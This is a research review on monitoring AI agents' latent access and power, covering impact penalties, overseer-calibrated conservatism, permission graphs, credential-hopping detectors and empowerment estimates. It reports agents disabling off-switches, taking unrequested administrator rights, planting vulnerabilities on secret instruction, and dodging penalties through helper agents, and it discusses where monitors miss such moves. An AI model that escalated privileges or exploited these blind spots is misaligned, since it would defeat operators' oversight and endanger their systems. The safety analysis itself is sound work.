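*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and the side-effect score measured how far it had disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. To create the one auxiliary goal, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps and a neural network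 learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became that goal's reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning the value function for this goal and 3.9 million training with the penalty.

Results varied by task. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP had 27.8% of the side effects on the easiest task, about three-quarters on a second and 63% on a third, where it also earned less reward. On the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, it had 39% of the side effects and 111% of the reward. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting board led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks, but usually earned no reward in the random one. AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which the experimenters did not expect and could not fully explain. When they raised λ well beyond its usual setting, the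 agent stopped moving.

These are good results for a training method, but they are much weaker evidence that growing access is an early warning sign. Only the off-switch board involved an agent gaining anything, and none of the experiments examined whether the penalty rose before the damage. Agents trained on the penalty had less effect on their surroundings, but the penalty could still be a poor predictor of any particular accident.

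### A version for language-model agents

Language-model agents do not come with value functions for auxiliary goals, and nobody can list the states of a company's network. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the values with ratings from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. Each overseer rates every action the agent proposes. The penalty for an action is the sum of how far each overseer's rating of it differs from that overseer's rating of a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The system then picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

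They also adjust λ during use. After each action, someone establishes the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, and the system updates:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the operator will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, so the rate of harm settles near one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss exceeds α by at most a term proportional to 1/t, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default is always harmless and that at least one overseer rates every other action differently from the default.

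The main experiment used 300 real software issues. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, using different levels of effort. Half the time, at random, it received a secret instruction to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the patches, each with four random files from the project for context. The least thorough patch served as the default.

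| Rule for choosing a patch | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of harm follow the targets closely, but the overseers' contribution looks small. An operator could ignore the overseers, deploy the most thorough patch on a random one in eleven issues, and use the default for the rest. This would also give an expected 5.0% vulnerable patches, and would solve about 13.5% of the issues. Using the overseers' ratings solved two or three more issues out of 300. The calibration worked here mainly by controlling how often the system took a risk, and much less by telling bad patches from good ones.

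In text adventure games with ethical annotations, the trade-off was better. In one game, setting a 10% target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable method with fixed-λ AUP on a grid where the number of animals an agent might harm varied with the seasons. Their method earned a reward of 70 and fixed-λ AUP earned 62, at nearly equal rates of harm of about 22.5%. Their method earned more because it was cautious in summer and moved freely in winter.

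Adapting this to access would require the overseers to estimate what the agent could do next, rather than give an opinion of a patch. They would have to rate something like "how easily could this agent now change a production record?", and these experiments don't test how well they would do it. The updating rule would also need reports of harm soon after it happened, but an agent that reads a key and keeps it produces no loss to report. Overman and Bayati consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run rate.

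### Who computes the values, and for what agent

A training penalty changes what an agent learns to do, whereas a monitoring measure only gives the operator a number, so the operator needs an alarm threshold instead of λ. The operator also needs a source for the values. In the gridworlds, the agent learned them by trial and error, but a company would be unwise to rely on an agent's own estimate of its abilities, especially if a low estimate would prevent an alarm.

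A direct method would be to copy the run into a sandbox after each action, give the copy an auxiliary goal, and count how often it succeeds. With three goals, 20 attempts per goal and a run of 50 actions, this would take 3,000 extra runs. The sandbox would need working replicas of the company's systems, because testing the production key on the real database could cause the harm in question. Refusals would also complicate the count, because a copy that declines to alter customer records may still have the access to do so.

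The agent's assumed skill matters even more, because AUP's values, like reachability scores, assume the best possible policy. A perfect planner loses very little by waiting one step, since it can still read the key on the next. If nothing else is changing, an action can raise a goal's value above the do-nothing value by at most a fraction 1 − γ of what a perfect planner could already attain. Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996, so the largest possible gain is 0.4%. The jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.1 to 0.9 in the build repair are possible only because those values are for an agent with limited knowledge and a limited number of tool calls. But if the operator assumes a weaker agent than the real one, the measure will miss some of what the real agent can do.

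### Delayed effects

The same feature of optimal values explains why AUP without a model of the board failed the off-switch test. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it at once was hardly better than waiting one step and then disabling it, so the penalty was only 1. If disabling the switch had been compared with being shut down, the penalty would have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Turner and colleagues fixed this by simulating what happens if the agent acts once and then does nothing for several steps, and comparing that with doing nothing throughout. Krakovna and colleagues also add up the differences over all later steps, because a comparison at a single moment misses anything that happens after it.

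These simulations would help with an agent that schedules a job to give itself administrator rights tomorrow, but less with a key that stays in a file, because a perfect planner can still read the key however long it waits.

### The choice of baseline

In training, the baseline matters because the agent adapts to it. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. If the penalty is measured against the starting state, the agent is penalized when a customer eats a dish, so it learns to take the dish off the belt. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this but leads to the failure on the vase board. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent keeps being penalized for the intact vase until it puts the vase back. AUP's stepwise baseline compares the latest action with doing nothing instead, so it penalizes each change only once.

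A monitor creates no such incentives as long as nobody trains the agent against its score, so an operator can choose the baseline on other grounds. The stepwise baseline is weaker here because it breaks a large gain into small ones. Suppose administrator rights alone raise the chance of changing a production record from 0.1 to 0.7, and the key then raises it to 0.9. The scaled penalties are 0.32 and 0.08. An alarm set at 0.4 would go off for the single combined action but not for the two separate ones. Comparing with an agent that never acted measures the whole gain. It also avoids counting a gain against the agent when an engineer leaves a payroll key in the secrets store, because the idle agent would have had the same opportunity.

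Doing nothing is not always a sensible reference point, though. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty. Similarly, if an agent is halfway through replacing a firewall and stopping would leave the network open, opening it a little further would barely count as a change. Overman and Bayati found their method robust to the choice of default. With a target harm rate of 10%, four different defaults gave rates between 9.8% and 11.1%. But λ adjusted to compensate each time, which a fixed alarm threshold would not do.

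Work on software agents is starting to make the comparison more concrete. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a side effect as a change to a designated outside system, relative to a null action, that the agent cannot undo freely and immediately. These systems include security permissions, so taking administrator rights would probably count as a side effect, but reading a key would not, because it changes only what the agent knows.

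*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares what agents do with what the user authorised, rather than with inaction. Across 201 office tasks and 11 frontier models, it found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. This baseline suits the problem of excess access better than inaction does.

### Helpers and other people

AUP measures only what the agent itself could do, so an agent can avoid the penalty by acting through another agent. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot in a long corridor earns reward when any robot presses a button at the far end. Entering an alcove along the way would let it teleport, and the auxiliary goal is to reach a second button, which it can do only by teleporting. Under the penalty, the robot zigzags to the first button, keeping a constant distance from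 the alcoves. But if it can build a second robot, it builds one and then does nothing forever. The second robot enters an alcove and teleports to the first button. The first robot's attainable utility doesn't change, so it incurs no penalty. The same argument applies to relative reachability.

Turner agreed in the comments that an agent can make the formal measurement stop tracking its real power, and he called this the main open problem for such measures. He thought the problem came from a design choice that could be fixed. He also noted that the example gives the robot extra actions, such as programming its helper to respond to requests.

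A company is in a better position than the designer of a general penalty, because starting a second agent or passing it a token usually leaves a record. The company can compute a single option set that covers the agent and everything it has started or can instruct. This fails if the second agent runs on somebody else's machines.

The calculation also leaves out the people who share the systems. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues object that AUP and relative reachability consider only the acting agent's future abilities, and they propose adding other agents' expected rewards to its own. In their test world, a factory has a single key and only two places to store it. An agent that leaves the key in the wrong place at the end of its shift loses nothing itself. Similarly, if an agent changes the administrator password on the build server, its own attainable values hardly change, but the engineers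 can no longer get in to stop it.

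## Permission graphs in computer security

To estimate attainable utility, an analyst has to judge how well an agent could pursue each goal on a list. Since the 1970s, security engineers have studied which rights someone could gain, given who holds which rights now. This question is narrower and needs less judgement, and they can answer it largely from records that many companies already keep, such as lists of accounts, group memberships and logins.

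### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table with a row for each subject, meaning a person or program that can act, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. In the build repair, the agent's row would have "read" and "write" under the repository, "read" under the build settings, and nothing under the production database.

The matrix changes as people grant and revoke rights. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models these changes as commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command for sharing a file checks that the person sharing it is the owner and then enters "read" in the recipient's row.

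Harrison and colleagues say a command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it before. They call a starting matrix unsafe for that right if some sequence of commands leads to a leak. Owners routinely share files, so nearly every useful system is unsafe in this sense. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. For an AI agent, an analyst would keep the agent's row and delete the engineers whom the company trusts not to hand over production access.

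They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every matrix and every set of commands. The proof uses rights to build a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the tape. Each subject's rights to itself record the symbol at its place on the tape, and one extra right marks where the machine is and what state it is in. Each command carries out one of the machine's moves, and when the machine reaches the end of the tape, a command creates another subject. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine enters its final state, which no algorithm can predict for every machine.

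This still leaves room for methods that work on particular systems. Much of the difficulty comes from creating new subjects. Without create commands, an algorithm can always find the answer, although it may take impractically long. The answer is also computable if every command performs a single operation, but that excludes something as ordinary as creating a file and becoming its owner. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a faulty assumption in the 1976 proof about how hard this special case is.)

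An agent that can open accounts or start other agents has create commands. Even so, if the number of steps is limited, an analyst who knows the rules can in principle always compute the option set, because there are only finitely many sequences to try.

### Take and grant

In the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the question has a fast answer. The time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the system. This work led to the take-grant model, which replaces the designer's own commands with four fixed rules. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, states them for a graph in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y:

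- **Take:** if x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over something else.
- **Grant:** if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has over something else.
- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights that it has.

In the build repair, administrator rights would give the agent the "take" right over the secrets store. The store has the "read" right over the production database, so the agent could take that right for itself.

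The analysis is fast because the model's rules are fixed, so a designer cannot add a condition such as "only after a manager approves" or "only until the job ends". Anyone with "take" over an account can acquire everything the account has. If a company's systems do enforce such conditions, the model will overstate the permissions an agent could gain.

The basic test also assumes that everybody cooperates in passing a right along, which is too pessimistic for most purposes. Snyder therefore defines theft as getting a right without any of its original holders granting it. Roughly, theft is possible when the thief can obtain the "take" right over someone or something that holds the right. The holder may still help in other ways, for instance because someone has tricked them. Snyder also shows how to find the smallest number of subjects who would have to act. For monitoring an agent, that number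 is probably as useful as the number of moves, since a route the agent can follow alone is more worrying than one that also requires two engineers to act.

### What one stolen credential opens

An attack graph maps the steps by which an intruder who controls one thing could gain control of another. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, built one for an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. Theirs is an identity graph, meaning that it includes only the steps that follow from accounts and permissions. Its nodes are machines, accounts and groups of accounts, and it has four kinds of arrow:

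- from a machine to each account that has logged in to it, because the machine can act for a logged-in user
- from an account to each group it belongs to
- from an account to each machine it administers
- from a group to each machine its members administer

To find out which machines a stolen credential opens, a program starts a list with the credential's account. It adds every node that an arrow from that account leads to, repeats this for each new node until there is nothing left to add, and then counts the machines on the list. In a small example from the paper, Alice's account administers her laptop and belongs to a project group that administers a test machine, so someone who takes over her desktop while she is logged in can reach two more machines. If an administrator removes her from the group, the attacker can reach only one more, the laptop.

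Dunagan and colleagues used eight and a half days of records from 2007 to build a graph with 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million arrows. They sampled 1,000 machines where somebody had logged in. From 981 of them, an intruder could have reached more than 1,000 others. The program Heat-ray proposes which arrows to remove and learns from an administrator's replies which removals are practical. After ten rounds of proposals, the number of machines with that much reach fell from 981 to 41. This drop was calculated by updating the graph, so achieving it in practice would require the company to make all 1,745 changes, some of which apply to groups of arrows.

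Simpler rules did much worse. Removing the machine permissions of groups that had both many members and many machines left about 500 of the 1,000 starting points able to reach more than 1,000 others. Limiting the most powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 770 able to do so. An arrow's importance can't be judged from the two nodes it joins, because it depends on what lies beyond them. The same is true of an agent's gains, since joining one group might give it access to a single printer or to most of the company.

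The original figure of 981 also means that latent access was already close to its maximum from almost anywhere in the organisation, so counting everything within reach would have been useless as a warning. The same was true in the build repair with no limit on moves.

Heat-ray normally ignores when each login took place and assumes that people will log in to the same machines again. The researchers also made a calculation that favoured the defender, in which an intruder could use a login only at the moment it happened. From the median machine, the intruder could still reach over 700 others within a day. The defender would have hours to notice, but only because the intruder has to wait for people to log in, which an agent that finds a stored key doesn't have to do.

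BloodHound, a widely used security tool, draws a similar graph for networks that run Microsoft's Active Directory, which many companies use to manage accounts. It looks for short paths to the most powerful accounts. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) groups it with Heat-ray as a way to tighten permissions before an attack. Neither tool detects someone already following a path.

### The build repair as a graph

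In the build repair, arrows lead from the agent to the repository and to the build server. One route from the build server runs through the staging token to the staging database. Another runs through administrator rights to the secrets store, then through the production key to the production database. As before, reading the token, taking administrator rights and reading the key each count as one move.

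| Point in the run | Held access | Latent access, with moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | repository, build server | staging database (1), secrets store (1), production database (2) |
| After reading the token | the above and staging database | secrets store (1), production database (2) |
| After taking administrator rights | the above and secrets store | production database (1) |
| After reading the key | all five systems | none |

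Searching from the agent still finds five systems at every point, but searching from a credential is more informative. The staging token gives access to one system, while administrator rights give access to two, the secrets store and, through it, the production database. If an engineer adds a payroll key to the store, administrator rights give access to three. An alarm that scored each new credential by everything it leads to would therefore rank administrator rights above the staging token, even before the agent read the production key.

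This is better than counting bits of empowerment, which gave needed and unneeded access the same score, and it doesn't require the analyst to list goals. But the production key opens only one system, so by itself it scores the same as the staging token. Someone still has to specify that customer data matters more than test data.

The graph also helps the company decide what to change. If the company closes the route from the build server to administrator rights, the agent's initial latent access falls from three systems to one, the database it needs.

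### Hopper: switching credentials to reach a new machine

The closest test of this warning sign used the logins of human employees. Ho and colleagues built a detector, Hopper, to find intruders moving between machines inside Dropbox, a file-storage company. They reasoned that an intruder usually starts on the machine of someone who lacks access to the valuable data. Hopper therefore looks for a chain of logins in which one person switches to credentials that are not their own and reaches a machine they could not reach before.

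Login records make both conditions hard to check because they list the time, the two machines and the account, but not who used it. Suppose Alice logs in to a server from her laptop, and within 24 hours someone logs in from that server to another machine with Bob's account. That person may be Alice. Hopper uses a 24-hour window because Dropbox ends remote sessions after that time.

If Bob did not log in to the server himself during those 24 hours, the switch is clear, and Hopper raises an alert if the chain includes any machine Alice has not used in roughly the past 30 days. This history only roughly approximates her permissions, since people have access to many machines they rarely need. If Bob also logged in to the server, either of them could have made the later login, so Hopper scores how unusual the path is and raises an alert only if it ranks with the most suspicious paths of the past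 month. The researchers set this second check to produce about five alerts a day.

The data covered 15 months, 634 accounts and 2,327 machines. Most of the 784 million logins came from things like printing, updates and automated jobs, and removing these left 3.5 million. The researchers used the first two months as history and tested Hopper on the other 13. They added 326 simulated attacks, and Dropbox's security testers carried out one more on the real network.

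Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%, including the testers' attack. It raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, about nine a day. An earlier detector, which looked for rare logins, raised nearly 28,000 false alarms in catching as many attacks. When the researchers allowed it about as many false alarms as Hopper, it caught 156 attacks.

Looking for a gain in access therefore worked much better than looking for unusual behaviour. Even so, Dropbox knew of no real attack of this kind during the period, so every alert was false apart from those caused by the testers' exercise. Any monitor of rare events has this base-rate problem. Many of the false alarms came from legitimate administration, such as administrators at a remote office setting up laptops for new owners, which caused 41.5% of the 2,216 false alarms about clear switches.

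The 94.5% detection rate also needs some caution, because the simulated intruders collected credentials and used them to log in to further machines, which is the behaviour Hopper was designed to find. The rate measures how well Hopper recognises this pattern in messy records, but doesn't measure how many real intrusions follow it. The testers' attack is better evidence, because the researchers fixed the detector's design before examining the attack, but it is only one case. The researchers also counted an attack as detected if Hopper flagged any of its logins, and did not measure how long before any damage the alert would have come.

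Hopper's success also depends on how Dropbox grants access. Ho and colleagues point out that an intruder may never have to switch credentials where many users have powerful accounts.

An agent's operator has better records than Dropbox's security team had. Errors in working out who had made a login contributed to 19% of the false alarms about clear switches and to over 49% of the other false alarms. A trajectory records which agent made each call, which removes most of that guesswork. It can also show when the agent read a credential, whereas login records show only when someone used it.

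But the same rule would probably flag the staging token, because the token belongs to someone else and the agent may never have used the staging database before. Hopper had a similar problem with service accounts, which employees share to run routine jobs. The researchers excluded about 42,000 logins involving these accounts after Dropbox's security team approved a list of them. Borrowed credentials are likely to be at least as common in agents' work, and a list of approved accounts would have to depend on the task.

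### Calls that are each permitted

In ordinary computer security, privilege escalation means gaining rights that one is not supposed to have, as when an ordinary user becomes an administrator. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define it for agents by what the task needs. For a user's request q, they let T_q be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it, where an action is a call to a tool or a message to another agent, with all its details. An agent escalates if at any point it takes an action τ outside that set:

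τ ∉ T_q

Escalation by this definition and growth in access can each occur without the other. If the build-repair agent deletes an unrelated file in the repository, it escalates, even though it could have deleted that file from the start. If it opens a file that it needs and happens to find the production key there, its held access grows, but it has not escalated. Both occur when the agent takes administrator rights, because it doesn't need them and they add to its access.

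Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T_q is often unknown in advance. Many tasks also have several reasonable solutions, so there may be no single smallest set. Their defence, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes and keeps a graph of how information flows between them, without trying to compute T_q. Rules about paths through this graph determine whether SEAgent allows an action, blocks it or asks the user.

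In the researchers' tests on standard collections of attacks, none succeeded against SEAgent, and it raised few false alarms in most settings. However, the researchers assume that agents escalate their privileges only when text from an adversary prompts them to. Irregular's experiments, where agents gained administrator access during routine office tasks, make that assumption doubtful. The tests don't show whether SEAgent would stop an agent that takes extra access on its own initiative.

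Tracking paths does help with calls that are harmless separately but harmful together. In an Android example from Ji and colleagues, one app can read the user's email credentials and another has internet access. If the first app passes the credentials to the second, the second can send them off the phone, even though neither app has exceeded its permissions.

Suppose one agent can read customer records to write a report and can send email to say that the report is ready. A simple permission graph has an arrow from the agent to the records and another to the email system, but nothing to represent emailing the records to a stranger. Chu makes the related point that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that runs through another. In this example, separate checks on the database and the email system could both pass even if the agent leaked the records.

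The value of a new permission also depends on which permissions the agent already has. Permission to send email adds little for an agent that can read only public documents, but a good deal for one that already has access to customer records. An alarm that gave each permission a fixed score would miss this difference.

In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop summarises a parallel result from access-control theory for systems where nobody can delete rights, subjects or objects. An algorithm can decide whether a right will leak if each command tests for only one right, but no general algorithm exists if a command may test for two.

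That result covers systems that can create new subjects and objects without limit. If the set of systems is fixed and rights are only ever added, a program can still account for combinations of rights. It adds every right or outcome whose conditions are met and repeats until nothing changes. Deciding which combinations to include is harder and requires someone who knows the business.

An agent that keeps permissions after it needs them can combine them with permissions it gains later. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, describes PORTICO, a system that issues temporary permissions and withdraws them as soon as the agent finishes the subtask. If the agent loses access to the customer records before it gains access to email, it has fewer ways to combine the two, although it may still remember what it read.

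The same review reports that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% in realistic conditions. None of the access control papers Rashidi reviewed addresses such actions. This gap is awkward for the definition based on T_q, under which every one of them would count as an escalation.

### Where the map is wrong

A permission graph includes only known routes. Heat-ray leaves out software flaws, and no graph can include undiscovered ones, such as those that agents used in some of the 2026 intrusions. Analysts can work around this by assuming that an intruder has already taken over a machine and counting what the intruder could reach from there, as Dunagan and colleagues did. The result shows how far the damage could spread, but not which machine an intruder will take over first.

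A graph can also be too optimistic if the analyst trusts a list of forbidden commands and leaves out the corresponding arrows. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 such lists in which between 69.0% and 98.6% had gaps, depending on the kind of gap, so many of the omitted arrows should have been included.

Other errors come from old or inaccurate records. Heat-ray's data came from periodic scans, so a permission could change between scans, and a compromised machine could misreport who administered it. In the Dropbox study, wrong information about machines and their owners caused nine of Hopper's 18 misses. A graph rebuilt every night may be adequate for finding excessive permissions, but for an agent that can create an account and use it within a minute, a company would need to update the graph during the run.

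Credentials in plain text are a more basic problem. People can learn what a document contains without having the right to read it, as in Miller and Shapiro's example of the copied file, so Bishop adds a second kind of arrow to the take-grant model to show the flow of information. The rules for taking and granting rights cannot use these arrows, because knowing what a document contains doesn't normally give anyone authority. Credentials are an exception, since someone who reads a password may be able to use the access it gives.

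A password or bearer token breaks this separation, because anyone who reads it can use it. In the build repair, the company's permission records would show that the agent may read the build settings, but not that the settings contain a token for the staging database. A graph drawn from those records would therefore lack the arrow to the database.

An operator with the full trajectory can fill in some of these arrows. Software can scan each tool result for anything that looks like a credential, check what it opens, and add the arrow as soon as the agent has seen the credential. This works for keys that the company issued. If the agent finds a key to somebody else's system, the company may have no record of what it opens, and trying the key to find out could be unauthorised access.

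## Estimating empowerment from the transcripts of language-model agents

Song and colleagues developed EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), a method that learns to estimate empowerment from a large batch of trajectories. It doesn't need accurate records of who can use what, as permission graphs do, or the results of actions the agent never took, as computing empowerment directly does. They tested it on agents that had to find a password and log in.

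The project started at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The project's web page, MATS's *EELMA* (2025), proposes the measure for "spotting when an agent is gaining unintended power". The published paper presents the measure mainly as a way to compare agents' capabilities without writing a test for every skill. The login experiment is a case study near the end of the paper.

### Effective empowerment

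Classical empowerment is the most influence an agent could have over its future. EELMA estimates effective empowerment, the influence the agent has when it behaves as it normally does. The term comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained software assistants to increase a simulated person's influence over a shared environment, such as the kitchen in a cooking game. They had examples of how the simulated people behaved, but not of how more skilful people would behave, so they measured influence under the actual behaviour.

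For an agent that follows policy π, the definition is:

𝓔(π) = average of I(aₜ ; s* | sₜ)

The agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and s* is a state that it reaches a random number of steps later, with near states more likely than distant ones. I is the mutual information between the action and that later state, given the current one, and the average covers the states the agent visits. A single action also has a score:

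𝓔(s, a) = average of log₂ [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)]

This compares how likely the later state was after action a with how likely it was whatever the agent did next.

An agent that presses one of two working light buttons nine times in ten has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits, although its maximum is one bit. Garg, Myers and colleagues warn in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) that effective empowerment can be far below the maximum. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, where agents moved around a small grid, removing the instruction to reason before each move cut the score from 0.19 bits to 0.01. That drop is useful for comparing capabilities, but a measure of access should not have changed, because the grid and the permitted moves stayed the same.

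Effective empowerment detects new access mainly through its use, which usually comes after the agent gains the access and leaves less time to respond. Suppose the build-repair agent reads the production key in some runs but never uses it. Its maximum empowerment over the company's systems rises, but reading the key adds no more to its effective empowerment than reading any other file. Effective empowerment reflects the new access only if the agent uses the key in at least some runs.

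### Two scores and their difference

EELMA works from observations, because a transcript contains text and not the underlying state. It has five steps:

1. A pretrained text encoder turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, and a small network compresses this list to 32 numbers. Different descriptions of the same situation should end up with similar lists. A program that counted exact strings would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states.
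2. The program samples an observation o, the action a that followed it, and a later observation o* from the same run.
3. It trains one score to pick out o* from a batch of 256 later observations, given only o.
4. It trains another score to do the same, given both o and a.
5. It subtracts the score without the action from the score with it, and averages the result over many samples.

If knowing the action makes it easier to recognise what happened later, the action had some influence. In symbols, the trained scores approximate:

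score with action ≈ log [P(o* | o, a) / P(o*)] + C₁

score without action ≈ log [P(o* | o) / P(o*)] + C₂

Subtraction cancels P(o*), the overall probability of the later observation, and leaves the ratio in the definition plus an error of C₁ − C₂.

The ratio measures how much an action changes what follows, whether or not the change favours the agent. Suppose agents at a login page type the right password in three out of four runs and always get in, and type a wrong one in the remaining runs and never get in. The right password raises the chance of getting in from 75% to 100%, which scores log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42 bits. A wrong password raises the chance of not getting in from 25% to 100%, which scores 2 bits. Even with perfect estimates, failing to get in would score almost five times as much as getting in, because it is rarer. If the agents typed the right password in every run, the score would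 be zero.

### Why an estimate can be negative

The logarithm for a single sample is negative when the later observation was less likely after the action than in general. But mutual information is the average logarithm, which is never negative when the probabilities are correct.

EELMA's probabilities are approximate. Song and colleagues explain that limited data and imperfect training can push the average below zero, and that C₁ and C₂ may not cancel when each true observation is compared with a limited number of others. Myers and colleagues, whose method EELMA adapts, note that a constant error does no harm in training an assistant, because adding the same number to every option doesn't change which option is best. But a constant error does matter for an alarm that goes off at a fixed score. C₁ can also vary with the action, so even a comparison between two actions from the same fitted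 model may include error unrelated to influence.

Large values are hard to measure for a different reason. A score trained to pick one observation out of 256 can register at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits. McAllester (2018) also proves, in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, that without assumptions about the data, no method can give a reliable lower bound that grows faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Establishing 30 bits could therefore take about a billion samples. Most estimates in the EELMA experiments are below one bit, so these limits probably had little effect on them.

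### Checks on small games

Song and colleagues compared EELMA with direct counting, which tallies how often each action led to each later state in the recorded runs. They used two games with few enough states to make this practical. In one, an agent running GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes on it. In the other, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, with four disks and 81 possible arrangements.

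The two methods ranked states similarly, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores also made sense. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored low, an agent with an open route scored higher, and an agent shut in by boxes it could move scored highest. In both games, moves that changed something scored higher than illegal moves.

The next test used a language model to reword the descriptions, so the same position appeared in many phrasings. Estimates from counting exact strings were then typically off by 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. However, the paper's appendix gives EELMA's average for the reworded Tower of Hanoi as 0.025 bits, against a true average of 0.295. An average that is 0.27 bits too low is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13, unless the two calculations weight the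 states differently. The grid results are more consistent, with an average of 0.155 bits against a true 0.134.

The appendix also reports that asking a language model to judge empowerment directly gave figures 10 to 25 times too high. That comparison is not very informative, because the model was told to give a score from 0 to 10, not a number of bits.

These checks suggest that EELMA approximates effective empowerment reasonably well in simple settings. They don't test whether effective empowerment is a good sign that an agent has gained access.

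### The login experiment

The login experiment used WebArena, a set of realistic websites in a closed test environment. One site is the administration panel of an online shop. WebArena normally logs agents in to it automatically, but Song and colleagues removed this step. To do any of the site's 182 tasks, an agent had to open a page that listed usernames and passwords, return to the login form and enter the right pair.

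GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step, but failed in all 20 runs without that memory. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 runs with memory, so the scores are compared only for GPT-4o with memory. Averaging the scores within each run and then across runs gives 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 for invalid ones, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. The table gives the averages over individual entries, with the number of entries in brackets.

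| What the agent typed | Valid | Invalid | Chance of so large a gap if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458) | 0.170 bits (22) | 32% |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244) | −0.152 bits (265) | under 0.1% |
| Either | 0.365 bits (702) | −0.127 bits (287) | under 0.1% |

The difference is clear for passwords but not for usernames, probably because the agent typed only 22 invalid usernames. Another reason, Song and colleagues suggest, is that a correct username gives no access until the right password follows it. But valid passwords score less than half as much as valid usernames, and barely more than invalid ones. If the score followed access closely, valid passwords should score higher than valid usernames.

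A likely explanation is that EELMA's estimate covers several future steps. Once the agent has typed the right username, it will probably get in, so the password adds less information about what comes next. This early signal could help an operator, but it would not show when the agent gained access.

The low scores for wrong passwords also depend on whether the agent could try again. Here it presumably could, so a wrong entry changed little. In the earlier example, a wrong password scored high because it ended the agent's chances. On a site that locked the account after one mistake, wrong passwords might well score higher than right ones.

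The experiment compared successful logins only with failed ones, but a monitor would also have to distinguish them from everything else an agent does. The paper also reports results for the ordinary version of the same site, where GPT-4o started out logged in. There, its estimated empowerment averaged 0.455 bits across all actions, more than the 0.365 bits for valid login entries. The comparison is rough because the environments differ and the errors in the two estimates may differ too, but it gives no reason to think that logging in would stand out among ordinary actions.

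### An authorised login

According to the paper's conference summary, the measure highlights moments when an agent gains "unexpected access or influence". In the experiment, the access was expected, because the agent's instructions at the start of each run included the address of the page with the credentials, and none of the tasks was possible without logging in. Logging in therefore expanded the agent's option set, but none of that expansion was excess.

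Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power. Their estimator never receives the task or information about who owns a credential. If the agent had used another administrator's password against instructions and then done the same things, it would probably have received a similar score. Classical empowerment has the same limitation.

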